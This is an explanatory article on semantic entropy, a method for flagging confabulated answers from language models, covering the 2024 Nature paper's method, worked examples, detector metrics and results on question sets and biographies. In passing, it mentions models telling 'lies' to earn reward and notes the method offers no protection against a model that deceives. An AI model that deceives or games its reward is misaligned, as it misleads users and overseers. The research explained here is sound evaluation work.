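# Semantic entropy for detecting confabulations: the 2024 Nature results and their reception

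## What is a confabulation, and how does semantic entropy detect one?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what should come next. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on such models. Their false answers read as fluently as their true ones, and a reader who does not know the subject usually cannot tell them apart. One lawyer used ChatGPT to look up legal precedents and got cases that did not exist. People commonly call such output "hallucination".

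Semantic entropy is a statistical method for flagging some of these errors without consulting any outside source. A program asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they vary. If they vary widely, the model's answer is probably unreliable. The method reached a broad audience in June 2024, when *Nature* published the paper. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) reported tests on trivia, biomedical questions, arithmetic problems and short biographies. Sebastian Farquhar, Jannik Kossen, Lorenz Kuhn and Yarin Gal did the work in the University of Oxford's computer science department. They call the errors that the method targets "confabulations".

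### How a language model produces an answer

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a question, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again for the next one, until the answer is complete. Because each token is drawn at random, the same question can yield different answers. Only the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, changes between runs. Each answer is called a sample.

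Whoever runs the model can adjust the token probabilities before each draw, mainly by setting the temperature, T. If z is a token's raw score, the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as the model computed them, a lower temperature makes the leading tokens more likely, and a higher one makes the weaker tokens more likely. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, gives an example with five candidate tokens whose probabilities are 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. At T = 0.5 they become roughly 0.73, 0.18, 0.07, 0.01 and 0.003.

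Two further controls exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, it removes the two least probable tokens from the five-token example.

None of these settings changes what the model has learned. At temperature zero, the formula would require dividing by zero, so many services instead take the most probable token at every step. A user at that setting tends to get the same answer each time. This looks like certainty, but it doesn't show whether the model favored that answer strongly or only slightly. Semantic entropy depends on how much the answers vary, so the method samples them at a temperature high enough for that variation to appear.

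### One word for several failures

In machine learning, "hallucination" first meant filling in details that the input did not supply. Engineers sometimes did this on purpose, as in early work on images of faces, and sometimes it was a fault, as when captioning software mentioned objects that were not in the picture. A common definition for language models is content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Other researchers define it by whether the output is true. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) apply the word to "confident, plausible falsehoods".

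*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples of how falsehoods that look alike can have quite different causes. In one, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in the autumn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen a particular date, or has seen it only once, has nothing to infer it from. By their analysis, if a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, a model trained on that text should be expected to get at least a fifth of them wrong before any further training.

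They also asked the same model how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The right answer is one, but in ten trials the model answered two or three. The model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) instead of letters, so the error doesn't come from a missing fact. A related model that first spells the word out in writing counts correctly. Other errors arise because a question, such as "Which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", differs from anything in the training text. Models also repeat misconceptions that the training text contained. A remedy for one of these failures may not help with the others. For example, cleaning up the training text would remove some copied misconceptions but wouldn't fix the letter-counting.

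Farquhar and colleagues focus on confabulations, which they define as fluent claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". Arbitrary means that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They give the example of asking a model "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that acts on a mutant form of the protein KRAS. The model sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes answers KRAS G12D, a different mutation, even though the instructions are identical.

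They set aside three other kinds of error, which they think can produce similar symptoms through different mechanisms:

- consistent errors that a model learned from faulty training data, common misconceptions among them;
- "lies", the authors' own quotation marks, that a model tells in pursuit of a reward because its training happened to reward them;
- systematic failures of reasoning, or of applying what the model learned to new situations.

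They think it is unhelpful to give these the same label as confabulation. The accompanying blog post, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, comes from the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group (OATML), which Gal leads. The post says more bluntly that "hallucination" has come to cover almost every kind of error, and that there is no reason to expect one mechanism behind them all.

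Under this definition, nobody can recognize a confabulation from a single answer, because whether an answer is arbitrary depends on what the model would have answered if sampled again. "KRAS G12D" might be a confabulation from one model and an error that another model makes consistently.

A detector that measures scatter among answers tests whether an answer is arbitrary but not whether it is wrong, so it covers only half of the definition of a confabulation. If a model answers G12C half the time and G12D half the time, every user gets the same warning, including the half who received the correct answer. Because the score applies to the question and the model together, Farquhar and colleagues describe the method as detecting when a question is likely to produce a confabulation.

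The paper's discussion attributes confabulations to a lack of knowledge in the model, but the test for arbitrariness can also catch errors with other causes. The letter-counting answers above varied between two and three, so the test would catch some of them, even though the problem was how the model handles spelling. Researchers also dispute whether "confabulation" is the right word, and some give it other meanings.

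### Where the method came from

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, February 2023) introduced semantic entropy, the core idea of the later Nature paper, to solve a problem peculiar to language. An image classifier's possible outputs exclude one another, so a picture in class 17 is not also in class 29, but many different sentences mean the same thing. A model that assigns similar probabilities to "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" is not uncertain in any way that matters to the person asking, but a calculation over exact wordings counts them as two different answers.

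They illustrate this with made-up probabilities for the question "What is the capital of France?" If the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy of that distribution, a standard measure of spread, is 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94. But the two Paris answers mean the same thing, so the distribution over meanings is 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, with an entropy of only 0.33.

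Kuhn and colleagues tested the idea on OPT, a family of freely available models, at sizes up to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used about 8,000 questions from each of two collections: TriviaQA, trivia questions the model must answer from memory, and CoQA, in which the model reads a passage first. As they had predicted, the sampled answers varied more in meaning when the model's answer was wrong. On TriviaQA, ten samples had 3.89 different meanings on average when the answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. On CoQA, the easier set, the figures were 1.77 and 1.27. Counting the different meanings therefore helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, and semantic entropy did better than the count. They also stated that the method does not protect against a model that deceives.

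A month later, *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), which cites Kuhn and colleagues' work, introduced a method based on the same intuition, that a model's sampled answers should agree if it has learned about a subject, and should diverge and contradict one another if it is making things up. The Cambridge researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about individuals, and then sampled 20 more versions of each. In the most accurate variant of the method, a language model judges whether each of the 20 versions supports a given sentence from the original passage. The sentence's score is the share of versions that do not support it. The method does not require the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial services did not disclose.

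SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence by how well the other samples support it, so a common answer and a rare answer to the same question get different scores, while semantic entropy gives the whole question a single score.

By 2024, Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford had moved to newer models, asked for answers in whole sentences instead of short phrases, added a version that doesn't need the model's internal probabilities, devised a procedure for longer texts, and revised their formula for estimating entropy. OATML reports that subtle bugs in the 2023 tokenization code had made the earlier results much worse than they should have been. The 2023 numbers are therefore a poor guide to how well the method works.

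### The method, step by step

In the question-answering experiments, Farquhar and colleagues have the model answer each question ten times, each time in one brief sentence. They sample at temperature 1, with top-p 0.9 and top-k 50, and change only the random seed between runs. They also sample one more answer at temperature 0.1, which they treat as the model's best answer and grade as right or wrong.

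Samples are nearly identical and carry little information if the temperature is too low, and they degenerate if it is too high. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5, and at 1.5 found that many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage the model had just read. Farquhar and colleagues did not find their version particularly sensitive to such details. The top-p and top-k limits may partly explain this, since they exclude improbable tokens that a high temperature would let through.

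Next, a program sorts the ten answers into clusters that share a meaning. Two answers belong in the same cluster if each implies the other, a test called bidirectional entailment. The test has to take the question into account, because the word "Paris" implies nothing on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it implies that the capital of France is Paris.

The first answer starts a cluster. The program compares each later answer with one member of every existing cluster and adds it to a cluster if the two answers imply each other. An answer that matches no cluster starts a new one. Ten answers require nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ.

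A second language model judges whether one answer implies another. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small model trained for this task. They checked it against 300 hand-labeled examples from each question set, and it was correct on about 93% for TriviaQA and 95% for CoQA. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues chose OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers, and its judgments agreed well with those of human raters.

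Clustering mistakes can wrongly raise or lower the semantic entropy. In the Nature experiments, when the model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The year does not imply the full date, so the program put the two answers into separate clusters and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. OATML describes the opposite mistake. Asked what encephalitis inflames, the model produced both "brain" and "central nervous system", and the clustering step treated them as equivalent, though they are not equivalent answers to that question. The order of comparison can also matter because the judging model sometimes accepts near-equivalents, so A may match B and B may match C while A does not match C. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this but did not find it a noticeable problem in practice.

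The probability of a sampled answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers tend to be less probable than short ones simply because they have more tokens. To correct this, Farquhar and colleagues average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. They acknowledge that this correction has little theoretical justification, though it has had some success in practice. They then add up the corrected probabilities of the answers in each cluster. Because of the length correction, these totals can exceed one, so they divide each total by the sum over all clusters. The result, P(c), is the estimated probability that the model's answer has the meaning c.

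**Computing the entropy.** The last step is a single formula:

SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

The sum runs over the clusters, and the logarithm is natural, so the entropy is in nats. The entropy is zero when one cluster holds all the probability, and for n clusters it reaches its maximum, log n, when the probability is spread evenly among them. The 2023 paper used a plain average of the logarithms. Weighting each logarithm by its probability, as the formula above does, should give the same value on average, but OATML reports that it worked much better in practice.

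OpenAI did not provide GPT-4's token probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments. For such models they use discrete semantic entropy, in which P(c) is the share of samples that fall into cluster c, so seven answers out of ten give 0.7. The formula is otherwise the same. They argue that, with enough samples, this version converges with the one that uses token probabilities, and the two performed about equally well in their experiments.

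Counting gives a coarse estimate when there are only ten samples. The smallest possible value above zero is 0.33, for a split of nine to one. A rare alternative can also be missed: if the model would give a different answer 5% of the time, ten samples will all agree in about 60% of cases. More samples would reduce this problem but take more computation. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 and saw no significant gain beyond ten, and OATML advises that about five is plenty. OATML roughly estimates that computing semantic entropy takes about ten times as much computation as answering the question.

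### A worked example

Suppose that somebody asks a model "What is the largest moon in the solar system?" and draws ten samples. Seven of them name Ganymede, which orbits Jupiter and is the right answer. Two name Saturn's moon Titan, and one names Callisto, another moon of Jupiter. The clusters have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying each share by the negative of its logarithm gives

0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80 nats.

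Other sets of samples would give other values:

| Ten samples | Entropy over meanings | Entropy over exact wordings |
|---|---|---|
| All name Ganymede, in ten different wordings | 0 | 2.30 |
| 7 Ganymede, 2 Titan, 1 Callisto, each moon always in the same words | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ten different moons | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| All name Titan, in the same words | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column illustrates naive entropy, a simpler measure that treats every wording as a separate answer. It gives ten paraphrases of one correct answer the same score as ten answers that each name a different moon. Farquhar and colleagues compute naive entropy from token probabilities instead of counts, but their version has the same flaw. In the University of Oxford's announcement, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, Farquhar said that earlier approaches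 could not separate a model's uncertainty about what to say from its uncertainty about how to say it, and that the new method can.

The last row of the table shows a kind of error that semantic entropy misses. Ten answers of "Titan" score zero, the same as ten answers of "Ganymede", although Titan is wrong. Until Voyager 1 reached Saturn in 1980, astronomers believed that Titan was the largest moon, because its thick haze made it look bigger than it is. A model that learned astronomy from books written before then could repeat the error every time. Farquhar and colleagues don't count consistent errors learned from training data as confabulations.

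### Two ways to grade a detector

An entropy of 0.80 does not by itself settle whether to trust an answer. In the moon example, the most common answer was right. Users have to choose a cutoff, and lowering it to reject more wrong answers also rejects more right ones. To compare detectors without choosing a cutoff, Farquhar and colleagues rely mainly on two summary numbers. Both require a set of questions for which the model's answers have already been marked right or wrong. For sentence-length answers, GPT-4 did the marking by comparing each answer with a reference answer.

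The table uses five invented questions to show how the two entropies work. Both are discrete and calculated from ten samples per question. The last column gives the grade for the extra low-temperature answer.

| Question | How the ten samples split | Semantic entropy | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | right |
| B | 9, 1 | 0.33 | right |
| C | 8, 2 | 0.50 | wrong |
| D | 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | right |
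| E | ten different meanings | 2.30 | wrong |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs. The wrong answer to E scores higher than all three right answers. The wrong answer to C scores higher than the right answers to A and B but lower than the right answer to D. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the correct order, so the AUROC is about 0.83. A detector that scored answers at random would average 0.5, and a perfect one would reach 1.

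Consistent errors lower the AUROC. If all ten samples and the graded answer make the same mistake on a sixth question, that question's entropy is zero, so it ties with A (a tie counts as half) and loses to B and D. Only 5.5 of the nine pairs are then in the correct order, and the AUROC falls to 0.61. The detector has worked as designed, but the grading counts every wrong answer as a target, whether or not it is a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues therefore call their results a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. The argument is sound, but it means that their experiments measure how well semantic entropy detects errors in general and do not directly measure how well it detects confabulations.

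AURAC, the area under the rejection accuracy curve, is a more practical measure of how much a system's accuracy improves when it declines to answer the questions that look most suspect. If the system answers all five of the original questions, it gets three right, for an accuracy of 0.60. If it refuses E, which has the highest entropy, it gets three of the remaining four right, or 0.75. If it also refuses D, accuracy falls to 0.67, because D was correct despite its high entropy. With only A and B left, or A alone, accuracy is 1. The average of the five figures is 0.80, which serves as the area under the curve in this small example.

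Unlike AUROC, AURAC depends heavily on how accurate the model is before any questions are refused. Refusing questions at random would leave the accuracy in the five-question example at 0.60 on average, so an AURAC of 0.60 would mean that the detector was no better than chance. Even a perfect ordering, with both wrong answers at the top of the list, would score only 0.87. A model that already answers nine questions in ten correctly would score about 0.90 even if questions were refused at random. AURAC is therefore a fair way to compare detectors only when they are tested on the same model and the same questions.

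## What did the experiments on factual questions and arithmetic problems find?

To test the detector, Farquhar and colleagues needed questions that language models often get wrong and that come with reference answers. They drew 400 test questions at random from each of five public collections and had the models answer in free text instead of choosing from a list. The examples below come from *Kernel Language Entropy*, a 2024 paper in which Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues published samples from the same five collections. Kossen and Gal worked on both studies.

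| Collection | Source of the questions | Example | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia quizzes | "What city, Chile's second largest, suffered an 8.8 earthquake in 2010?" | Concepción |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Reading-comprehension exercises on Wikipedia passages | In which year of the 20th century did Harvard release an important document on American education? | 1945 |
| BioASQ | A yearly contest in biomedical question answering | "What is the purpose of Macropinocytosis?" | It lets cells engulf outside material |
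| NQ-Open | Real Google searches | Who played the gorilla in the Cadbury advert? | Garon Michael |
| SVAMP | Elementary-school word problems | Steven has 14 peaches. Jake has 6 fewer than Steven and 3 more than Jill. How many does Jill have? | 5 |

Some of these collections come with passages that contain the answers. Farquhar and colleagues withheld them because the models made too few errors to study with the passages available. A user who gives the model a relevant document should therefore see fewer errors than these experiments produced. Without its passages, SQuAD tests memory instead of reading, and some of its questions become vague. One question, for example, concerns a document that Harvard released in the 20th century, and only the passage makes clear which of many it is.

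Farquhar and colleagues write that they withheld the passages for every dataset, but SVAMP must be an exception. One of its problems asks how many peaches Jill has, which can't be answered without the story about Steven and Jake. Nikitin and colleagues state that they kept the story for SVAMP, and Farquhar and colleagues presumably did the same in the Nature experiments.

Six open models from 2023 answered the questions: Meta's LLaMA 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B), Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. "Chat" and "Instruct" mean that developers trained the model further to follow requests. The University of Oxford's announcement lists GPT-4 among "six open-source LLMs", but GPT-4 is not open-source and was not one of the six. Farquhar and colleagues used it to grade answers and, in a separate experiment, to write biographies.

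Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on 400 questions from each of five collections, for a total of 12,000 graded answers. For each question, the model gave ten answers at temperature 1 and one at low temperature, as the previous section described. The answers averaged 96 characters, about one sentence. GPT-3.5 did the entailment checks, and GPT-4 graded the low-temperature answers. The researchers compared these grades with their own judgments and found GPT-4 the most reliable of the graders they tried. Outside experts later questioned the use of one language model to grade another.

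### The competing detectors

Naive entropy uses the same ten samples as semantic entropy but treats every wording as a separate answer. Any advantage of semantic entropy over naive entropy must therefore come from the clustering.

P(True), which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, asks the model to judge its own answer. The prompt lists the ten samples as brainstormed ideas, then gives the model's best answer and asks whether it is (a) true or (b) false. The probability that the model assigns to "a" is the confidence score. To improve the results, Farquhar and colleagues included up to 20 examples with correct verdicts in the prompt, but fewer when the questions were long, because the models could read only a limited amount of text at once. Kossen, Han and colleagues explain in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) that such examples teach the model to expect errors where the brainstormed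 answers vary widely in meaning. P(True) therefore uses much the same evidence as semantic entropy, but the model weighs that evidence itself.

The third baseline, embedding regression, uses a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict whether the model will answer correctly, without sampling any answers. Farquhar and colleagues trained the classifier on the model's final hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text internally. They set aside 400 training questions from each collection for the methods that need them. Kadavath and colleagues had done something similar by retraining their entire language model, which takes far more computation and is harder to reproduce.

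Semantic entropy uses no graded examples, so it had less information than P(True) or embedding regression. But embedding regression needs only one pass through the model, whereas semantic entropy needs ten samples and a round of comparisons. The tests compare accuracy without accounting for the computation each method needs.

### Averages over the 30 pairs

| Detector | Graded examples it uses | Average AUROC |
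|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | none | 0.790 |
| P(True) | up to 20, in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | none | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | a training set | 0.687 |

When comparing one wrong answer with one right answer, the baselines put about 30% of pairs in the wrong order, while semantic entropy misordered 21%, roughly a third fewer. Semantic entropy also had the highest average AURAC.

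The average for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the three model families and across sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. P(True) improved as the models grew. Farquhar and colleagues concede that P(True) might become more competitive with very capable models that are honest and understand the subject well, but add that these are not the cases in which a good uncertainty estimate matters most.

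Embedding regression, which uses a trained classifier, did worse when it was trained on one collection of questions and tested on another. For each test collection, Farquhar and colleagues trained the classifier separately on each of the other four and averaged the four results. This resembles ordinary use, where people ask questions unlike those in any training set. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training. It also outperformed the classifier when the training and test questions came from the same collection. Farquhar and colleagues infer from this that confabulations are a main category of error, since the classifier can in principle learn to spot errors of any kind. However, the classifier had only 400 examples from which to set thousands of weights, and a larger training set might have narrowed the gap.

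Farquhar and colleagues give no standard errors. They argue that the spread in scores reflects the choice of models and collections more than the method, and that a consistent ranking across collections is better evidence. That is reasonable, but scores from 400 questions also vary by chance. Nikitin and colleagues estimated this variation by resampling their test questions 1,000 times. For the two largest models, they reported margins of 0.02 to 0.04 on the AUROC of semantic entropy for each pair of model and collection. Variation of this size cannot plausibly explain a lead of 0.09 averaged over 30 pairs, but it could explain the differences among the three baselines, and perhaps those among models scoring between 0.78 and 0.81. The 30 pairs are also not independent tests, because every model answered questions from the same five collections. Five other collections might give a different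 average.

### Results for each collection

Results differ widely among the collections, which the averages don't show. Nikitin and colleagues give detailed figures for the two largest models in the Nature study. They asked for sentence-length answers and sampled as that study did, but clustered the answers with DeBERTa, the small entailment model, and used Llama 3 8B Instruct for grading. Each cell lists AUROC, then AURAC.

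| Collection and model | Semantic entropy | Naive entropy | P(True) | Embedding regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B | 0.77 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.73 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.79 |
| TriviaQA, Falcon Instruct 40B | 0.79 / 0.72 | 0.68 / 0.66 | 0.72 / 0.69 | 0.76 / 0.69 |
| SQuAD, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B | 0.66 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.63 / 0.64 |
| SQuAD, Falcon Instruct 40B | 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.66 / 0.61 | 0.63 / 0.61 |
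| BioASQ, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B | 0.74 / 0.90 | 0.69 / 0.90 | 0.86 / 0.92 | 0.70 / 0.89 |
| BioASQ, Falcon Instruct 40B | 0.85 / 0.90 | 0.75 / 0.87 | 0.87 / 0.89 | 0.74 / 0.85 |
| NQ-Open, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B | 0.71 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.44 | 0.78 / 0.50 | 0.58 / 0.39 |
| NQ-Open, Falcon Instruct 40B | 0.78 / 0.43 | 0.71 / 0.38 | 0.71 / 0.37 | 0.73 / 0.39 |
| SVAMP, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B | 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.59 / 0.58 | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
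| SVAMP, Falcon Instruct 40B | 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.68 |

The second number in each cell, the AURAC, depends mostly on how many questions the model can answer correctly. On BioASQ, P(True) ranks the LLaMA model's answers much better than semantic entropy does (0.86 against 0.74), but its AURAC is only 0.02 higher because the model rarely errs there and so gains little from refusing questions. On NQ-Open, the AURAC of 0.47 means that, averaged over all cutoffs, fewer than half of the answers the model still gave were right.

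Semantic entropy averages 0.70 for LLaMA 2 Chat 70B over the five collections in this table, well below the 0.78 to 0.81 in the Nature study, which used the same model and collections. The clustering model is a likely cause. According to Nikitin and colleagues, the Nature study's supplement found that DeBERTa agreed with human raters 80% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 87% of the time. A different grader may also have contributed. Llama 3 8B Instruct matched human graders in 90 of 100 cases that Nikitin and colleagues checked.

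The ranking of the detectors also changed. Across the same 30 pairs of model and collection, semantic entropy still beat naive entropy in 80% and embedding regression in 70%, but P(True) beat semantic entropy in 57%. Semantic entropy's lead over the first two baselines thus seems robust to a change of clustering model and grader, but its lead over P(True) does not.

### Arithmetic problems

Unlike questions in the other four collections, each SVAMP problem contains all the information the model needs, so errors come more from faulty reasoning than from missing facts. Farquhar and colleagues exclude systematic failures of reasoning from their definition of confabulation. In the peach problem, a model might always misread the last step and give Jill 3 more peaches than Jake instead of 3 fewer. It would answer 11 in all ten samples, and the entropy would be zero. A model that makes random errors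 would give varied answers, which semantic entropy would flag.

The results for SVAMP disagree more than those for any other collection. In the table above, semantic entropy has its lowest AUROC on SVAMP, or ties for its lowest, with both models, and P(True) and embedding regression both do better there. But *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025), a Spotify study of LLaMA 2 Chat 7B, found SVAMP the easiest of four collections. With five samples per question, semantic entropy reached about 0.85 on SVAMP and between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other three. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) used the same procedure for two models on SVAMP and got 0.88 for LLaMA 2 7B and 0.70 for Falcon Instruct 7B. Some of this gap could depend on whether a model's mistakes tend to be random or systematic, but none of these studies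 sorted the arithmetic errors by type. The Nature result for arithmetic therefore supports the modest claim that semantic entropy gives some information about which answers are wrong, and that how much it gives depends heavily on the model.

### Short answers

Farquhar and colleagues also ran the experiments with answers of a few words instead of a sentence. Kossen and colleagues, who used both formats on four of the same collections, estimate that asking for full sentences makes answers about six times as long.

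Farquhar and colleagues used a simpler grading rule for short answers, counting one as right if its F1 score exceeded 0.5. The F1 score measures word overlap with the reference answer and penalizes both missing and extra words. For the gorilla question, where the reference is "Garon Michael", the answer "Michael" scores 0.67 and passes. "Garon Michael played the gorilla in the Cadbury advert" is also correct, but it scores only 0.44 (not counting "the") because most of its words are not in the reference. The sentence-length experiments therefore needed GPT-4 as a grader.

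Short answers should also help naive entropy, which counts paraphrases as disagreement, because a model that has to name a city in one word has few ways to paraphrase it. The short-answer experiments of Raveendran and colleagues fit this expectation. Averaged over the same five collections, semantic entropy beat naive entropy by about 0.03 for LLaMA 2 7B and 0.05 for Falcon Instruct 7B, compared with 0.10 in the Nature study's sentence-length tests. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but clustering probably helps less for one-word answers than the main results suggest.

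### Four examples from the Nature paper

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with four questions put to LLaMA 2 Chat 70B. For each question, they show three of the sampled answers and the classification from both kinds of entropy.

| Question | Sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Naive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sector of construction covers refineries, power generation, mills and manufacturing plants? | The industrial sector, in three different wordings | not flagged | flagged |
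| What does the protein STARD10 do? | Regulates the cell's internal skeleton; inhibits an enzyme in the formation of sex cells; regulates fat metabolism in the liver | flagged | flagged |
| Of which country is fado the national music? | Portugal, in nearly identical wording | not flagged | not flagged |
| When did BSkyB launch its digital service? | 1998; 1 October 1998; 1 October 1998 | flagged | not flagged |

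For the first question, the answer was correct and only the phrasing varied, so naive entropy raised a false alarm that clustering avoided. One sample had "heavy industrial" instead of "industrial", and GPT-3.5 classified the two as equivalent.

STARD10 is a protein that transports lipids, the class of molecules that includes fats. The model's low-temperature answer said it regulates an unrelated growth pathway, and the three samples gave three other functions, of which only the last is close to correct. Because both the wording and the meaning vary, both kinds of entropy flag the error. The answers to the fado question don't vary, and both correctly don't flag the model's answer.

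Naive entropy avoids the false alarm on the BSkyB question, described in the previous section, because the wording of the answers barely changes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the difference between a year and a full date would matter in some contexts but probably does not here. Bidirectional entailment cannot account for how precise an answer the person asking wants.

Nikitin and colleagues found a more severe case of the same fault, also with LLaMA 2 Chat 70B. They asked who introduced uniformitarianism, the principle that today's geological processes also shaped the Earth in the past. The sampled sentences correctly credited James Hutton, but some added that he was Scottish, that he was a physician, or that he published the idea in 1785. DeBERTa treated only two of the answers as equivalent, so semantic entropy was high. The more detail the answers include, the more often two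 correct answers will fail to imply each other. Nikitin and colleagues proposed a measure that gives partial credit for similar answers, and it outperformed semantic entropy in most of their tests.

Farquhar and colleagues chose their four examples to show how the method behaves, so their success rate doesn't measure how often the method succeeds in general.

### What an AUROC of 0.79 means for a user

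The 79% figure is neither the share of wrong answers that the detector catches nor the chance that a flagged answer is wrong. Both of those depend on the cutoff, and the second also depends on how often the model is wrong.

If the scores of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.79 that flagged 70% of the wrong answers would also flag 27% of the right ones. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 questions for a model that gets 60% of them right and for one that gets 95% right.

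| | 60% right | 95% right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 280 of 400 | 35 of 50 |
| Right answers flagged | 162 of 600 | about 257 of 950 |
| Chance that a flagged answer is wrong | 63% | 12% |
| Chance that an unflagged answer is wrong | 22% | 2% |

With the weaker model, the warnings are useful because most flagged answers are wrong. Withholding them raises accuracy from 60% to 78%, but the user loses 44% of the answers. With the stronger model, seven in eight flagged answers are correct, so a warning would be a poor reason to withhold an answer. It could still be worth having if it triggers a quick check, such as a web search.

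In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues say that a user of the method can be "moderately confident" of ruling out a careless error, and warn against relying on it too much. They strongly recommend that anyone who deploys it look at real examples from the intended use, because whether two answers count as equivalent depends on the question.

*Nature* accepted the paper in April 2024, and the blog post noted that newer models had already appeared. Models have improved greatly since then and get far more of these questions right, so a detector with the same AUROC would now produce results closer to the right-hand column than to the left. The 2024 experiments could not show whether the AUROC itself would stay the same for newer models.

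## Does the method find false claims in longer texts such as biographies?

The answers in the previous section were about one sentence long and usually made a single point. Longer texts, such as summaries, letters and biographies, can mix true claims with false ones, and one score for the whole text would not show a reader which claims to doubt. Farquhar and colleagues therefore adapted semantic entropy to score each claim in a paragraph separately, and tested this version on short biographies.

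### Why sampling the paragraph again does not work

Having the model write a biography ten times and clustering the results could easily give the maximum entropy even if all ten were accurate. Two texts share a cluster only if each implies the other, and a biography that covers someone's schooling does not imply one that covers their marriage, so each biography could land in its own cluster.

Regenerating one sentence at a time, with the earlier text held fixed, has the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues found that the new sentences often covered different aspects of the person, such as family in one sample and profession in the next. The samples then vary even if the model is sure of every fact, because it could mention the facts in many orders.

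In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) later compared scoring whole texts with scoring individual claims, using biographies written by five models. When they computed semantic entropy over whole biographies, the correlation between that score and the share of correct claims in each biography ranged from 0.31 to 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they scored the claims one by one with questions, much as Farquhar and colleagues do, and averaged the scores, the correlation was higher for all five models, at 0.37 to 0.56.

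### From a paragraph to claims, and from claims to questions

The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model splits the paragraph into factual claims, each in its own sentence. Farquhar and colleagues checked the splits in their test and agreed with all of them.
2. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim might answer. The prompt asks for three varied questions, rules out yes-or-no questions and forbids using the claim's own facts in the question. Running the prompt twice gives six questions.
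3. The model that wrote the paragraph answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. It sees the part of the paragraph that comes before the claim.
4. A program clusters the three answers together with the original claim and computes discrete semantic entropy, the version based on counts.
5. The program averages the entropy over the six questions to get the claim's score.

The original claim and three new answers can split in only five ways, so each question's entropy takes one of five values: 0 if all four agree, 0.56 for a split of three to one, 0.69 for two and two, 1.04 for two, one and one, and 1.39 if all differ. If the new answers agree with one another but not with the claim, the entropy is 0.56 instead of zero. Farquhar and colleagues include the claim partly to catch questions that the model has understood in a completely different way from the original text.

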